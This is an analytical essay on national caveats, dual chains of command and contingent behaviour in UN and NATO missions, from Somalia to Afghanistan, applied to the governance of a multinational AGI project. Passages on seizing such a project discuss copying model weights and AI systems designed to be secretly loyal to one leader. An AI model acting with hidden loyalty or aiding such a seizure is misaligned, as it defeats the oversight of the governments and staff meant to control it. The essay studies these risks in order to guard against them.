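# National caveats and the splitting of multinational military commands, with their lessons for a joint AGI project

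## What a multinational command is and why it bears on a joint AGI project

A multinational command is a military headquarters that directs troops from several countries under one officer, the force commander. The countries only lend these troops. Each country's troops, called its contingent, normally come with their own officers and stay in contact with their home government. A contingent therefore has two superiors, the force commander and its home government, who usually want the same thing.

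A force commander gives a contingent a lawful order, within the force's mandate, to search a district for weapons. Before sending anyone out, the contingent's commander calls the defence ministry at home, and the search goes ahead only if the ministry agrees.

In July 1993 UN officials accused General Bruno Loi, who led the Italian contingent in Somalia, of taking orders from Rome and not from the UN command in Mogadishu, The Independent reported. The UN force, commanded by the Turkish general Cevik Bir, was hunting the warlord Mohamed Farah Aideed, while Loi favoured negotiation. One official said that slowness to follow orders was tolerable, but "you can't have someone operating differently" (The Independent). The UN demanded Loi's recall. Italy's foreign minister, Beniamino Andreatta, learned of the demand from journalists and was "appalled", according to *UN dismisses Italian general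 in Somalia* (Clough, 1993). The UN itself was unsure whether it had any right to dismiss a contingent's commander, and its spokesman said that officials were still discussing it. Talks then calmed the row. The Independent's *Italy makes peace* cites Italian newspaper reports that Loi would stay until his tour ended in September.

People working on an artificial intelligence project staffed by several governments would have the same double loyalty. The record of multinational commands, though it comes largely from infantry battalions, is therefore relevant to how such a project might behave under strain.

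### Who sends the troops

UN Peacekeeping describes soldiers in UN missions as "first and foremost members of their own national armies". Their governments second them to the UN (lend them while remaining their employer) and continue to pay and promote them. The UN reimburses each government at a standard rate, which was about $1,428 per soldier per month when AsiaNews' *Peacekeeping missions* reported it.

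The largest contributors of personnel to UN missions are mostly not great powers. The United Nations' *Uniformed Personnel Contributing Countries by Ranking* (2026) lists 47,298 troops, police, staff officers and other experts in the field on 28 February 2026. Rwanda, Nepal, India and Bangladesh each supplied over 4,000, and together more than a third of the total. The five permanent members of the Security Council, any one of which can veto a mission, supplied about 2,600, including 1,661 from China and 20 from the United States. Half of the 117 contributing countries had 41 people or fewer deployed. A few dozen observers and staff officers could not hold a road or a building on their own, so they are hardly a working contingent.

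Governments take part for various reasons. Some want the reimbursement, which matters most where military pay is low. Others want to improve their standing with an ally, give their officers experience, or calm a war near their own borders. The reason for joining tends to shape what a government will later permit. One that sent a battalion as a favour to the United States will probably accept fewer casualties than one that fears refugees or rockets from a neighbouring country.

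Multilateral peace operations are shrinking. In *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 58 UN and non-UN operations in 2025, with 78,633 personnel in total. That was the fewest personnel in at least 25 years and just over half the 2016 figure.

### ISAF, KFOR and the UN missions

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) operated in Afghanistan from 2001 to the end of 2014. The UN Security Council authorised it but did not run it. At first it guarded only Kabul and the area around it. Countries took turns commanding it for six months, so it needed a new headquarters every half year and was constantly looking for the next volunteer to lead it. NATO, the alliance of North American and European states, took command on 11 August 2003 and extended the force north, west, south and finally east, covering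 the whole country by October 2006. NATO's *ISAF's mission in Afghanistan (2001-2014)* says that the moves south and east drew its troops into fighting a growing insurgency. As a result, governments that had joined to help secure Kabul were now involved in a war. At its height ISAF had more than 130,000 troops from 51 nations. By September 2014 it had 41,124 from 48 nations, under the American general John F. Campbell, according to NATO's *International Security Assistance Force* (2014).

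The Kosovo Force, KFOR, is also a NATO operation and is still running. It entered Kosovo on 12 June 1999, after NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia, with some 50,000 troops and a mandate from Security Council Resolution 1244. On paper its chain of command is simple. The KFOR commander reports to a NATO headquarters in Naples, and any change in the size of the force needs the approval of the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit. NATO's list of KFOR commanders includes British, German, Spanish, Italian, Norwegian, French, Hungarian and Turkish generals, but no Americans. An Italian, Major General Roberto Vergori, took over from a Turkish officer on 14 October 2026, NATO (2026) announced. In April of that year NATO (2026) put the force at about 4,600 troops from 31 countries. It is due to shrink further in stages, with the cuts timed to each country's own troop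 rotations, according to European Western Balkans' *NATO will gradually reduce the peacekeeping force in Kosovo over the next year* (2026).

UN peacekeeping differs from both because the UN itself runs the missions, under its peacekeeping chief in New York, Jean-Pierre Lacroix. In Somalia, the Secretary-General chose the force commander with the Security Council's approval. UN Peacekeeping's *Peacekeeping factsheet* listed eleven operations in early October 2026. One of them, in Western Sahara, closed on 31 October after 35 years because the Security Council did not agree to renew it. The force in Lebanon, with around 7,500 peacekeepers, is due to stop work at the end of the year, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026).

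A UN command can be less unified in practice than on its organisation chart. In Somalia, the Turkish force commander had an American deputy, and the Secretary-General's special representative was a retired American admiral who had recently served in the White House. James Dixon, a US Navy officer who studied the mission, concluded that the American commander there lacked unity of command and that the UN never achieved even unity of effort, in which contingents work towards the same end whoever commands them. In *United Nations Operation in Somalia II*, he dates the trouble from May 1993, when the UN took over the operation from an American-led coalition that, by his account, had run it successfully.

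### What a joint AGI project would hold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single agreed definition. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, offers a usable one in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The paper defines AGI as an AI model, or a set of models, that matches the most capable people at essentially every economically important cognitive task.

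Training such a system produces an enormous file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the system, and a copy works as well as the original, so the weights are an obvious thing to steal or bargain over. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that countries left behind would threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, to get access to the leader's weights.

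In a joint AGI project, several governments sponsor and oversee the development of AGI. Proposals vary in how much the partners share. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes leaving daily decisions to the United States and giving other countries a say over a few major ones. One stated purpose, given in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is to curb the leading country's ability to "slide into a dictatorship".

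That fear is part of a wider one about power seizure, in which a person, a group or a government takes illegitimate control of a state or of the project itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt this. It argues that even dictators need soldiers to fire and clerks to process decrees, and can fall if enough of these people refuse. AI systems that did this work could be designed to be loyal to one person, openly or in secret, and a few insiders might keep the strongest systems for themselves. The danger is greater when one project is far ahead of all others. The paper advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, and to "coup-proof" any project they do centralise.

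A joint AGI project might well be centralised in this way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states fund together, and warns that in the worst case it could help an oppressive or illegitimate government to monopolise the technology. Pooling the work of many countries in one place makes the project more valuable to seize. It is an open question whether drawing its staff from many countries would protect it.

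### Collusion or a national split

The hopeful view is that a multinational staff makes a joint AGI project harder to seize. Anyone attempting it would need help from those who control the computers and those who guard the weights, and silence from those who would notice an odd training run. If the staff come from several nations, some of these accomplices must be foreigners, and each approach to a foreigner risks exposure to another government. Even willing conspirators would have to settle who rules afterwards, and an American and a French engineer are unlikely to accept each other's president. On this view, a seizure requires collusion, meaning secret cooperation among people of several nations, which is hard on that scale.

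The case for mixing nationalities is that people from different countries are less likely to all join the same plot. Suppose a plot needs five particular people, and each has a one-in-ten chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is one in 100,000. If they are compatriots who would all follow the same leader, the chance is one in ten, because they in effect make a single decision. The numbers are invented, but the case rests entirely on the gap between the two chances, which exists only to the extent that the five decide independently.

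*AGI and World Government* makes the related argument that when several governments share control, the others can oppose one that turns authoritarian. Extending this argument from governments to staff requires assuming that an engineer on loan will act as an individual under pressure, or at least as a check on compatriots.

The rival prediction is that, contrary to that assumption, people will obey their home governments in a crisis. A joint project would then undergo a national split, breaking into groups that each follow their own government. Nobody would have to conspire to form these groups, because they already exist. Their members share a language and an employer, and they know who is senior and whom to call. Unlike conspirators, they need not think they are doing anything illicit, since a seconded engineer can regard an instruction from the ministry at home as an ordinary order.

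Afghanistan is the main reason to take this seriously. For *NATO in Afghanistan*, Auerswald and Saideman drew on more than 250 interviews with senior officials. They found that domestic politics shaped the rules each country gave its troops, including national caveats, which are a government's restrictions on what its troops may do in a multinational force. Presidential and single-party governments imposed different constraints from coalition governments. The political scientist David Lake, praising the book, wrote that despite NATO's centralised structure each country's forces "remain subordinate to national political leaders". The core of ISAF, the multinational force in Afghanistan, was an alliance with decades of common planning. But software engineers may not behave as soldiers do, since soldiers are the people most thoroughly trained to obey a state.

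The two predictions can both be right, because they concern different plotters. A mixed staff might stop a project director with private ambitions but not a prime minister who orders fifty nationals to lock a server room. Both predictions also assume that the project depends on its staff. If AI systems did most of the work, a plotter might need few accomplices of any nationality, and a government that recalled its engineers might remove little of the project's capacity.

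### Refusing, leaving and taking

"Splitting" can mean at least three things. A contingent may refuse an order and stay where it is, it may leave, or it may take something that the force's members hold in common. Evidence about one of these has little bearing on the others.

Loi's conduct in Mogadishu, as the UN described it, was a kind of refusal. The Italians stayed in the force and in their sector but followed a different policy. Refusing is easy, and a government can reverse it the next day, so it is probably common. It is probably also under-reported, because a contingent can move slowly or say it is short of fuel without openly refusing. In an AGI project, a national group could refuse by declining to start a training run or approve a release, which would stall the work but leave the model weights where they were.

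A member gives up more by leaving, and leaving is harder to hide. After American air raids on Mogadishu, of which Loi reportedly heard only at the last minute, Italy said it would propose pulling its troops out of the city unless the countries involved agreed on a single command and a single policy, according to The Independent. Italy used this threat to bargain, and it was milder than a threat to leave the mission. Engineers who left a joint AGI project would reduce its staff, as departing soldiers reduce a force, but they would also take with them knowledge that may be valuable to a rival project at home.

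The case that matters most for power seizure is a government taking the joint force's assets, and ordinary peacekeeping offers the least evidence about it. A battalion generally brings its own rifles and vehicles and ships them home again, so even many orderly departures from UN missions would be little guide to what a government would do if the force's most valuable possession were a file that its own nationals could copy. Copying would leave the original in place, so the other partners might not learn of it for some time. The closer precedents are joint commands that broke up while holding weapons that more than one successor wanted.

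## What governments hand over to a multinational commander and what they keep

A government that lends troops to a multinational force gives the force commander a specified part of its authority over them and keeps the rest. Armed forces have standard names for the parts, because "command" covers less authority between allies than within one army. A general with a brigade at home can usually move it, break it up, punish its soldiers and decide which of its trucks to repair first. The same general commanding that brigade for an alliance could do only some of these things.

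### NATO's degrees of command

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) defines five main degrees of authority over troops, each narrower than the one before.

| Degree of authority | What the holder may order | What the holder may not order | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | Anything, in operations or administration | No limits except national law | The troops' own national chain, always |
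| Operational command | New missions, deployments, the reassignment of troops to other formations | Administrative matters | A NATO commander, if the government agrees |
| Operational control | Specific tasks, usually limited by function, time or place | Separate use of parts of a unit; administration; logistics | A NATO commander, as the usual minimum |
| Tactical command | Tasks that serve a mission set by a higher commander | A new mission | A subordinate commander |
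| Tactical control | Movements, usually local, that an assigned task requires | A new task | A local commander |

Full command never passes to an ally. In the doctrine's words, it "exists only within national services".

Suppose a government lends a battalion of 600 soldiers in four companies. A NATO commander with operational command could send one company to guard an airfield, attach another to a different brigade and give the other two a new mission. With only operational control, the commander could send the whole battalion to the airfield, perhaps only until a date the government had set, but could not split off a company without the government's permission.

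NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) gives practical reasons for keeping a unit whole. Its parts share supplies, and in a mixed formation one country's troops may depend on another's. There is probably also a political reason, since a parliament that has voted to send a battalion to one province can keep track of it more easily if it stays together. Operational command and operational control also differ in geographical reach. A commander with operational command, in most cases NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, can use the troops anywhere in the assigned area, while operational control covers only the plan that the member governments have approved in the North Atlantic Council.

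Tactical command and tactical control cover more local decisions. If a higher commander has set the mission of holding the valley, a brigade commander with tactical command of the battalion can order it to hold a particular bridge. An officer with only tactical control can tell the battalion which road to take to the bridge and when to cross.

According to NATO, governments normally transfer operational command, operational control or both. NATO commanders can then delegate tactical command or tactical control to their subordinates. No NATO commander receives administrative control, which covers personnel, supply and services. A government may grant some control over logistics, but this does not cover supplies the country owns unless the terms of transfer include them. An allied general may therefore be able to decide when a country's fuel convoy moves but have no right to give the fuel to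 another contingent.

### Transfer of authority

Troops travel to a NATO operation on the alliance's timetable, but their governments hand over authority only when the troops arrive, in a formal step called the transfer of authority. Each government attaches its own conditions, such as limits on what the troops may do, where and for how long.

NATO distinguishes between transfer, which moves authority from one chain of command to another, and delegation, which passes it down within a chain. Commanders can't delegate more authority than they received, so if a government confines its battalion to the north, the restriction binds the supreme commander and every officer below.

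After the transfer, the country that sent the troops keeps full command of them and still handles discipline. It may also keep some say over maintenance, supply, transport and medical care. NATO acknowledges that national chains of command "often exist alongside" its own.

Britain's national chain of command runs through a headquarters at Northwood, near London. Under the British additions to NATO's doctrine, the chief of the defence staff gives operational command of British forces to a joint commander, normally based there. When the troops join a coalition, the joint commander normally appoints a national contingent commander, a senior officer who looks after British interests in the force. Britain also keeps "multiple touchpoints" in NATO headquarters so that the defence ministry retains oversight.

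National law limits what a commander can ask for, however much authority the government has transferred. Some NATO members do not let their soldiers use deadly force to protect property, so a commander who needs guards for a warehouse has to check whose soldiers may shoot at looters. NATO asks contingents to give early notice of such caveats, but a commander's list may still go out of date. NATO warns that governments may add new caveats, or cancel a deployment, as political will changes. In Afghanistan, some contingents also had an officer with a "red card", the power to tell the command that their country would not take part in an operation.

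### The UN's version

The United Nations (2019) describes a similar arrangement in *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations*. Governments give the Secretary-General "UN operational authority", the right to use their troops for a mission's tasks, and the Secretary-General exercises it through the head of the mission. It is full authority to issue operational orders, but only under a particular Security Council mandate, for an agreed period and inside the mission area. A government that wants its troops back early must give "adequate prior notification", but the definition doesn't set a number of days.

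The force commander receives "UN operational command and control", which covers assigning tasks and setting objectives for individuals, units and sub-units. In the UN's usage, a battalion is a unit and a company is a sub-unit, so on paper a UN force commander can split a battalion. A NATO commander with operational control cannot. Few soldiers would guess this from the two organisations' reputations, which suggests that written authority is a poor guide to what a commander can actually get done.

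The contributing government keeps administrative control, including pay and benefits, and exercises it through a national contingent commander in the mission area. The policy confines this officer to administrative matters and forbids any harmful influence on operations. Yet the force commander is to consult the officer, "as appropriate", when assigning tasks to units. In a small contingent, the officer may well command the battalion too. In practice, this officer can warn the force commander that the home government would dislike an order.

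Discipline also stays mostly with the government. The force commander must maintain good order, but the contributing country has the right to investigate its soldiers and the responsibility for punishing them. The UN may make a preliminary inquiry, and may investigate the case itself if the country does not start in time. It may also send people home early for misconduct or other reasons. UN officials were unsure whether they had this power in General Loi's case, and a government might still contest it.

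Staff officers whom governments send individually may not command units, which helps keep each national group intact. Plans for replacing an absent commander must also take account of the contingent's own succession procedure. If a battalion's colonel falls ill, the replacement will therefore probably come from the same country, and the soldiers will seldom have a foreigner as their immediate superior.

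Paragraph 53 of the policy forbids troops under UN command to act on "national direction or instruction". Anyone who receives such an instruction must tell the UN chain of command immediately. If it contradicts UN orders, the mission reports it to UN headquarters in New York, which takes it up with the government "as required". The paragraph specifies no penalty for a government that gives such instructions or for a soldier who follows them.

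Paragraph 54 allows a contingent to take a dispute over how the UN is using it to its own government. The dispute might concern its tasks, its location or a conflict with its rules of engagement. The national contingent commander must first raise the matter with the force commander and then with the head of mission. If they cannot settle it, the contingent commander may submit it to the government at home, which may discuss it with the UN's peacekeeping chief. The paragraph does not specify whether the troops must carry out the disputed order in the meantime.

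The two paragraphs are formally consistent, since asking a government to take up a complaint differs from taking its orders, but in a satellite phone call the difference is slight. A minister who tells the contingent's commander "we would support you if you objected" has given no instruction, but the commander understands that the minister wants an objection.

The 2019 policy replaced a version from February 2008 and was due for review by October 2021. It still appears to be the UN's current policy, because the UN's *Guidance and Learning Resources*, a list with entries dated as late as 2026, includes it and no successor.

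### The right of appeal in the world wars

In the spring of 1918, after a German offensive had broken through the British line in France, the Allies put the French general Ferdinand Foch in charge of strategy on the Western Front. Their agreement, reached at Beauvais on 3 April, left tactical direction to the national commanders-in-chief and let each of them appeal to his own government if he thought Foch's instructions endangered his army.

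The British commander, Field Marshal Douglas Haig, could have used this right in July, when Foch wanted British divisions moved south to meet an expected attack in Champagne. The War Cabinet in London was uneasy and reminded Haig that he could appeal. He sent the divisions anyway because he judged that Foch's plan was worth the risk.

Lord Gort, who took the British Expeditionary Force to France in 1939, served under similar terms. He had to carry out the orders of the French commander of the north-eastern front, but could appeal to London before obeying any order that appeared to endanger his force. This right was stronger than the one paragraph 54 gives a UN contingent, because Gort did not have to appeal through the French chain of command first.

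On 25 May 1940, with German forces between his army and the main French armies, Gort called off the British part in a planned attack to the south and used the two divisions to protect the route to the coast instead. He made the decision himself, and London authorised the retreat to the sea the next day. A right of appeal is useful only when there is time to appeal, and Gort had none, so he acted on his own view of what his country needed and left the governments to respond afterwards.

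### Why the home chain tends to win

Economists would call the contingent commander's position a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, but the agent has separate interests and knows things the principal cannot easily check. The contingent commander has two principals, the force commander and the home government, an arrangement economists call common agency.

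Suppose the two principals give incompatible orders. Disobeying either one will cost the officer something if that principal finds out and can punish it. As a rough model, let *p* be the chance that a principal learns of the disobedience and *c* the cost that the principal can then impose. A self-interested officer follows the home government when

*p*(home) × *c*(home) > *p*(force) × *c*(force).

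The force commander can usually see whether a company has moved, so *p*(force) is high. The problem is *c*(force), because the commander can only complain, write a poor report or ask for the officer's removal. Under the United Nations policy, the heads of a mission's joint offices do appraise the officers who work there. But a board at home decides an officer's next promotion, and it may care more about what the ministry thinks.

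An officer's home government pays him, can end his career, and controls the courts martial. If a colonel refuses a UN order on his ministry's instructions, only his own country can try him, and it would have to prosecute him for doing what it asked. It has strong reason to prosecute him if he obeys the UN against the ministry's wishes.

Direct communications make an officer more likely to obey his own government over the multinational commander. A government that learned of an order a week late had to trust its officer's judgement, whereas a ministry that gets a call before each patrol can make the decision itself. Governments can also use supply to control their troops whatever the officer chooses, because a battalion without national fuel or spare parts will stay where it is, even if its colonel is loyal to the mission.

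The government can also take the whole contingent home. A force commander can ask for repatriation too, but this is a weak threat because the force would lose soldiers it needs. A government can threaten withdrawal much more easily because it gets its soldiers back, though it may lose some standing with its allies and, in a UN mission, forgoes the reimbursement.

The model leaves out loyalty. Officers swear an oath to their state and mostly want to keep it, which makes them more likely to side with their government. Haig's choice in 1918 went against this tendency, and an officer who has spent months beside another contingent may be reluctant to leave it exposed. The model also applies only when the principals disagree, and on an ordinary day both want the same road patrolled.

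Answering to both a force commander and a government also gives a contingent's commander some freedom. A colonel who thinks an attack is foolish can tell the force commander that his government has forbidden it, and the force commander has no easy way to check. The colonel can also tell his government that the force commander insists on a mission he himself favours. Some of what looks like interference by governments may therefore be the contingent's own reluctance. The effect on the force commander is the same, but a remedy aimed at the ministry would not address the cause.

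The same reasoning would apply to an engineer on loan to a joint AGI project if a ministry at home still set the engineer's salary and chose their next post. The project's director might see all of the engineer's code and still have little power to reward or punish them. Changing who pays and promotes the engineer would probably do more to alter their incentives than a rule against taking instructions from home.

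### One order, two chains

Suppose a militia is threatening a town in the east of a country where the UN has a mission. The force commander wants to send a company of 120 soldiers there from a battalion based in the north, two days' drive away. Under the UN policy, the order would go down the mission's chain of command roughly as follows, and it could stop at any step.

1. Mission headquarters. The decision should follow consultation among the head of mission, the chief of staff, the head of the police and the head of mission support, and the head of mission must agree. The order stops if the head of mission fears a row with the host government, or if nobody can find the trucks.

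2. The national contingent commander. The force commander consults this officer, who says that the company came to patrol villages and has not trained to defend a town. A force commander who will need the contingent's goodwill next month may drop the idea here. No record of a refusal will exist.

3. Sector headquarters. The order passes through a sector commander, possibly from a third country, who is about to lose a company and may ask for a replacement first.

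4. The battalion. Its colonel has to find vehicles, ammunition, rations and a medical team, much of it the property of the home government. The colonel can report that half the armoured vehicles are under repair. This may even be true.

If the order gets through, a captain sets off with the company. Meanwhile, the national contingent commander has called their own government, perhaps sooner than paragraph 54 allows, and the order is also passing through a second, national chain of command.

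5. The defence ministry. Officials compare the order with the memorandum that the government signed with the UN and with what it told its own parliament. Paragraph 53 bars the troops from acting on the ministry's instructions, but the officials can let the contingent's commander know that they share his doubts. They may also consent on condition that the company returns to base by dark. If the militia comes at night, this is as good as a refusal.

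6. The minister. Officials who expect casualties will ask the minister, who may ask the cabinet. In some countries parliament has a say as well. An election in three weeks could be enough to stop the company.

7. New York. The force commander has to refer to UN headquarters anything likely to affect relations with a contributing government. If the head of mission still insists, the peacekeeping chief talks to the country's diplomats. By then the militia has probably attacked the town or moved on.

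The obstacles inside the mission are easier to clear because the head of mission can overrule the force commander, who can overrule the sector commander and send an inspector to look at the colonel's vehicles. Nobody in the mission can overrule the minister. The peacekeeping chief can only persuade, and has a reason to press gently, since the government could respond by giving notice that it will withdraw. Even if nobody refuses outright, the order fails if it takes longer than the emergency lasts.

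In a NATO operation, the same order might not reach the battalion. If the battalion's government had transferred only operational control, the commander could not detach one company without that government's consent, and sending the battalion out of the north might also breach a condition of the transfer. The commander could ask for an exception or for operational command, but it would often be quicker to find another contingent whose government had already agreed to this kind of task. An experienced commander will probably make these inquiries before writing the order.

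## National caveats in Afghanistan

On 7 February 2006 ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, had to find willing troops within hours because hundreds of demonstrators had stormed the gates of a Norwegian base at Meymana, in the north-west. The base housed a provincial reconstruction team, a small unit that combined security work with support for local government and development. RFE/RL (2006) reported four deaths and conflicting accounts of who was responsible. The provincial governor said the Norwegians began shooting after demonstrators fired guns and threw hand grenades, while Reuters reported that Afghan police had fired on the crowd.

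The Norwegians called for help. Two Dutch F-16 fighters flew over the crowd, according to Norwegian defence officials, but the nearest ground troops did not come. *NATO at War*, the first chapter of Auerswald and Saideman's 2014 book on NATO in Afghanistan, says ISAF could not send these troops because national caveats barred them from leaving their assigned areas. The most important of these contingents was the German one. British troops, then moving into Helmand province in the south, eventually sent a relief force. A senior American general told Auerswald and Saideman that "it was a near thing".

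Auerswald and Saideman attribute the attack on the base to a misunderstanding about a non-governmental organisation's work, whereas the Norwegian paper Ny Tid linked it to protests against cartoons of Muhammad. The timing of the German decision matters more for the question of command. Germany had restricted its troops' movements before the attack, so no German officer had to refuse an order that day.

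### What the caveats forbade

*Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) reports that NATO commanders in Afghanistan worked under 50 to 80 known caveats. It cites an October 2006 talk in Washington by General James Jones, then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, and a June 2008 interview with General Karl-Heinz Lather, chief of staff at the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium. The total is a poor measure of how much the caveats mattered, because a ban on leaving the north and a ban on carrying certain passengers each count as one.

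Many caveats limited where troops could go. According to Auerswald and Saideman's 2009 conference paper *NATO at War*, Rick Hillier, a Canadian general who commanded ISAF in 2004, thought the most significant caveat was whether a contingent could operate south of the Hindu Kush mountains, since the risks were greater in the south and east.

Other caveats ruled out certain kinds of operation. Some contingents were allowed to defend themselves but not to attack, and some were not allowed to operate at night or in snow. At least one was barred from missions alongside the troops of a historical rival. Some governments forbade their battalions to split into the smaller groups that counter-insurgency often requires. One ally apparently would not carry Afghans in its helicopters, even injured Afghan soldiers.

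Governments also restricted the use of force. A contingent might have orders not to fire unless fired on, or not to hold prisoners beyond a set number of hours.

Under a duty to call home, the contingent may carry out an operation only if someone in the capital approves it first. A late reply can have the same effect as a ban. Even the United States, which gave its troops few restrictions, could be slow to answer. In January 2002, American commanders in Bosnia wanted permission to collect six terrorism suspects from a prison in Sarajevo. Washington took a couple of days to decide, and protesters gathered outside in the meantime.

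Governments declare some caveats to NATO but are less open about unwritten ones, which a force commander may discover only when a contingent declines a task. Officers also told Saideman and Auerswald about "soft caveats", which a deployed unit imposes on itself because it expects a political row at home. These will not appear on any list. More than one senior commander called the unstated restrictions "insidious".

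A government can also restrict its troops by limiting the equipment it sends. Germany had few armoured helicopters in Afghanistan and was unwilling to use its other helicopters instead, so its troops could do less than their written rules allowed. The word "caveat" had become an accusation. In interviews, German officers denied that their country had any caveats, then admitted that their troops faced several restrictions.

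### Playing the red card

Caveats cover requests that a government has foreseen, while the red card lets a contingent refuse requests that nobody expected. In most contingents, the senior officer held the red card and used it according to his or her government's instructions.

A famous refusal of a NATO order came in Kosovo in June 1999, before NATO went to Afghanistan. Russian troops had moved to take control of Pristina airport, and General Wesley Clark, then the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, ordered the leading British troops to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements. Mike Jackson, the British general in charge of the NATO force on the ground, told him, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Clark appealed to Jackson's superior, Charles Guthrie, Britain's chief of defence, who did not help him. Clark later wrote that everyone understood that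 nations could override orders at any time, as Auerswald and Saideman recount.

### Coalitions and personal histories

In a 2012 article, Saideman and Auerswald try to explain why some governments imposed tight caveats and others almost none. They draw on about 85 interviews with senior officials and officers, including a former prime minister, two former defence ministers and two commanders of ISAF. More than 30 of the interviewees were Canadian, 15 German and 10 French. Most spoke anonymously. Because many countries keep their rules secret, Saideman and Auerswald rated each country's caveats as tight, medium or loose using interviews, press reports and the few documents they could obtain.

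Their explanation starts with the type of government. In a coalition cabinet, parties with different views of a war have to agree on a deployment. The least enthusiastic party can demand caveats in return for its consent. Loosening them later requires every party's consent again, so they tend to last. A president, or a prime minister whose own party has a majority, has less need to bargain and can impose many caveats or none.

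Saideman and Auerswald predict what such a leader will do from the career of the leader, or of whoever the leader has put in charge. Some decision-makers care mostly about whether the mission succeeds, so they give officers wide discretion. Others worry more about how their own troops behave, perhaps because they have lived through a scandal, and they impose restrictions. Saideman and Auerswald apply this argument to three countries, starting with Canada, where the rules changed a great deal under governments of the same general type.

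### Canada: from asking to telling

In 2002 Canadian troops served in Operation Enduring Freedom, the American-led campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which ran separately from ISAF. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Pat Stogran, needed advance approval for any mission that might cause collateral damage, such as harm to civilians. Any mission involving several hundred armed soldiers might do so, and in effect Stogran had to seek approval from Canada every time. He feared he might have to stand by and watch war crimes, as officers had done in Bosnia and Rwanda.

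For some of his successors, the calls were only a formality. Andrew Leslie, who led the Canadian contingent in Kabul in 2003, found that Ottawa almost always agreed, often immediately. Requests to use special forces were approved less often. Auerswald and Saideman report that Peter Devlin, who commanded NATO's effort in Kabul under Leslie, thought about half of them succeeded.

Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, who took over from Devlin in 2004, had a harder time. His written instructions required him to get permission from national headquarters before Canadians joined any operation that might expose them to "a higher degree of risk". A reply could take 24 hours or more, and on a few occasions Lacroix had to look for another country's troops while officials in Ottawa deliberated.

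Hillier, who commanded the whole of ISAF during part of the same period, could not freely use the troops of his own country. A Canadian colonel ran the contingent under fairly strict caveats, and Hillier had to call Ottawa if he wanted to overrule him. He often relied on more flexible contingents instead, and later referred to the Canadian battalions as "CAN'T BATs", a pun on NATO's abbreviation CANBAT. He faced these limits because Ottawa had given him authority as a NATO commander but had given authority over Canadians to someone else.

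In 2005 Hillier became Canada's chief of the defence staff, and the rules loosened quickly. Colonel Steve Noonan, the senior Canadian in Afghanistan in 2005 and 2006, could act first and explain afterwards. His successor, Brigadier General David Fraser, said of his tour, "Everything I did over there was notification, not approval." Fraser led Canadian troops in Operation Medusa in the summer of 2006, their most intense combat since the Korean War. Tim Grant, who followed him, sent soldiers out of Kandahar province to help the British in Helmand, and said he made 99 per cent of the operational decisions himself.

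Saideman and Auerswald attribute the change to who was in charge. Hillier's predecessor, Ray Henault, confirmed in an interview that the 1993 Canadian mission to Somalia had influenced his decisions. Soldiers on that mission beat a detainee to death, and the scandal led to the disbanding of a regiment and the resignation of successive chiefs of the defence staff. Hillier had served in the Balkans, where tight rules frustrated him, and he set out to manage risk, whereas Henault had tried to avoid it.

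The timing fits this account, but Canada also moved its main effort from Kabul to Kandahar at around the time Hillier took over. A contingent that had to call home for approval before every risky patrol could have done very little in Kandahar, so the new mission may have required looser rules whoever was chief. Past experience is also easier to use in hindsight than in prediction. Hillier knew about Somalia too, and according to the article he learned more from Canada's reaction to the killing than from the killing itself. Forecasting an officer's caveats would therefore require knowing what lesson he had drawn from his experience, as well as the experience itself.

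Canada also had minority governments from 2004, which might have been expected to accept caveats in exchange for votes in parliament. Saideman and Auerswald reply that the opposition parties were too divided to impose restrictions together. This is plausible, and parliament did influence how long the mission lasted, but their explanation adds a condition to the theory after the fact. Canada had loosened its caveats within a few months, but it later tightened them again. In late 2010 the government announced that from the following summer Canadian troops would only train Afghans, away from combat.

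### Germany and France

German troops were largely confined to northern Afghanistan, where Germany led the NATO command. The defence minister could let them leave temporarily if ISAF's success required it, and in 2009 a group of German electronic warfare specialists worked at Kandahar's large, well-defended airfield. German training teams of 30 to 40 soldiers lived and worked with Afghan battalions, but because of the restriction, they stayed behind when the battalion they advised went to fight in another region.

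When NATO adopted rules that allowed more offensive operations, Germany did not block them but added a remark prohibiting lethal force "unless an attack is taking place or is imminent". As a result, German soldiers could not fire on attackers who had begun to retreat or move to a new position. The German parliament had also forbidden involvement in Operation Enduring Freedom. German reconnaissance aircraft took pictures for ISAF, but Germany could not share them if someone might use them for counter-terrorism. Auerswald and Saideman point out that this restriction could exclude the United States and Britain, two of the allies who did most of the fighting, because they belonged to both operations.

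The Bundestag had to approve the deployment every year. Its mandates set a ceiling on troop numbers and sometimes covered particular equipment, such as the AWACS radar aircraft that Germans helped crew. Officials consulted important members of parliament before drafting each mandate, and ministers wrote detailed instructions with parliament's likely reaction in mind. Much of this fits the theory well. Germany had coalition governments throughout, and the caveats stayed mostly the same even when the governing parties changed.

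An episode from 2009 fits less well. As violence increased around Kunduz, in the German area, the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, lifted restrictions on some offensive operations and on heavy weapons at a general's request. Members of the Bundestag's defence committee were surprised to learn of this in July. Saideman and Auerswald use the secrecy as evidence that ministers feared parliament. The change is also evidence that a single minister in a coalition could loosen a caveat without renegotiating it. It may not have lasted in practice, because an airstrike near Kunduz that September killed many civilians and caused an outcry in Germany.

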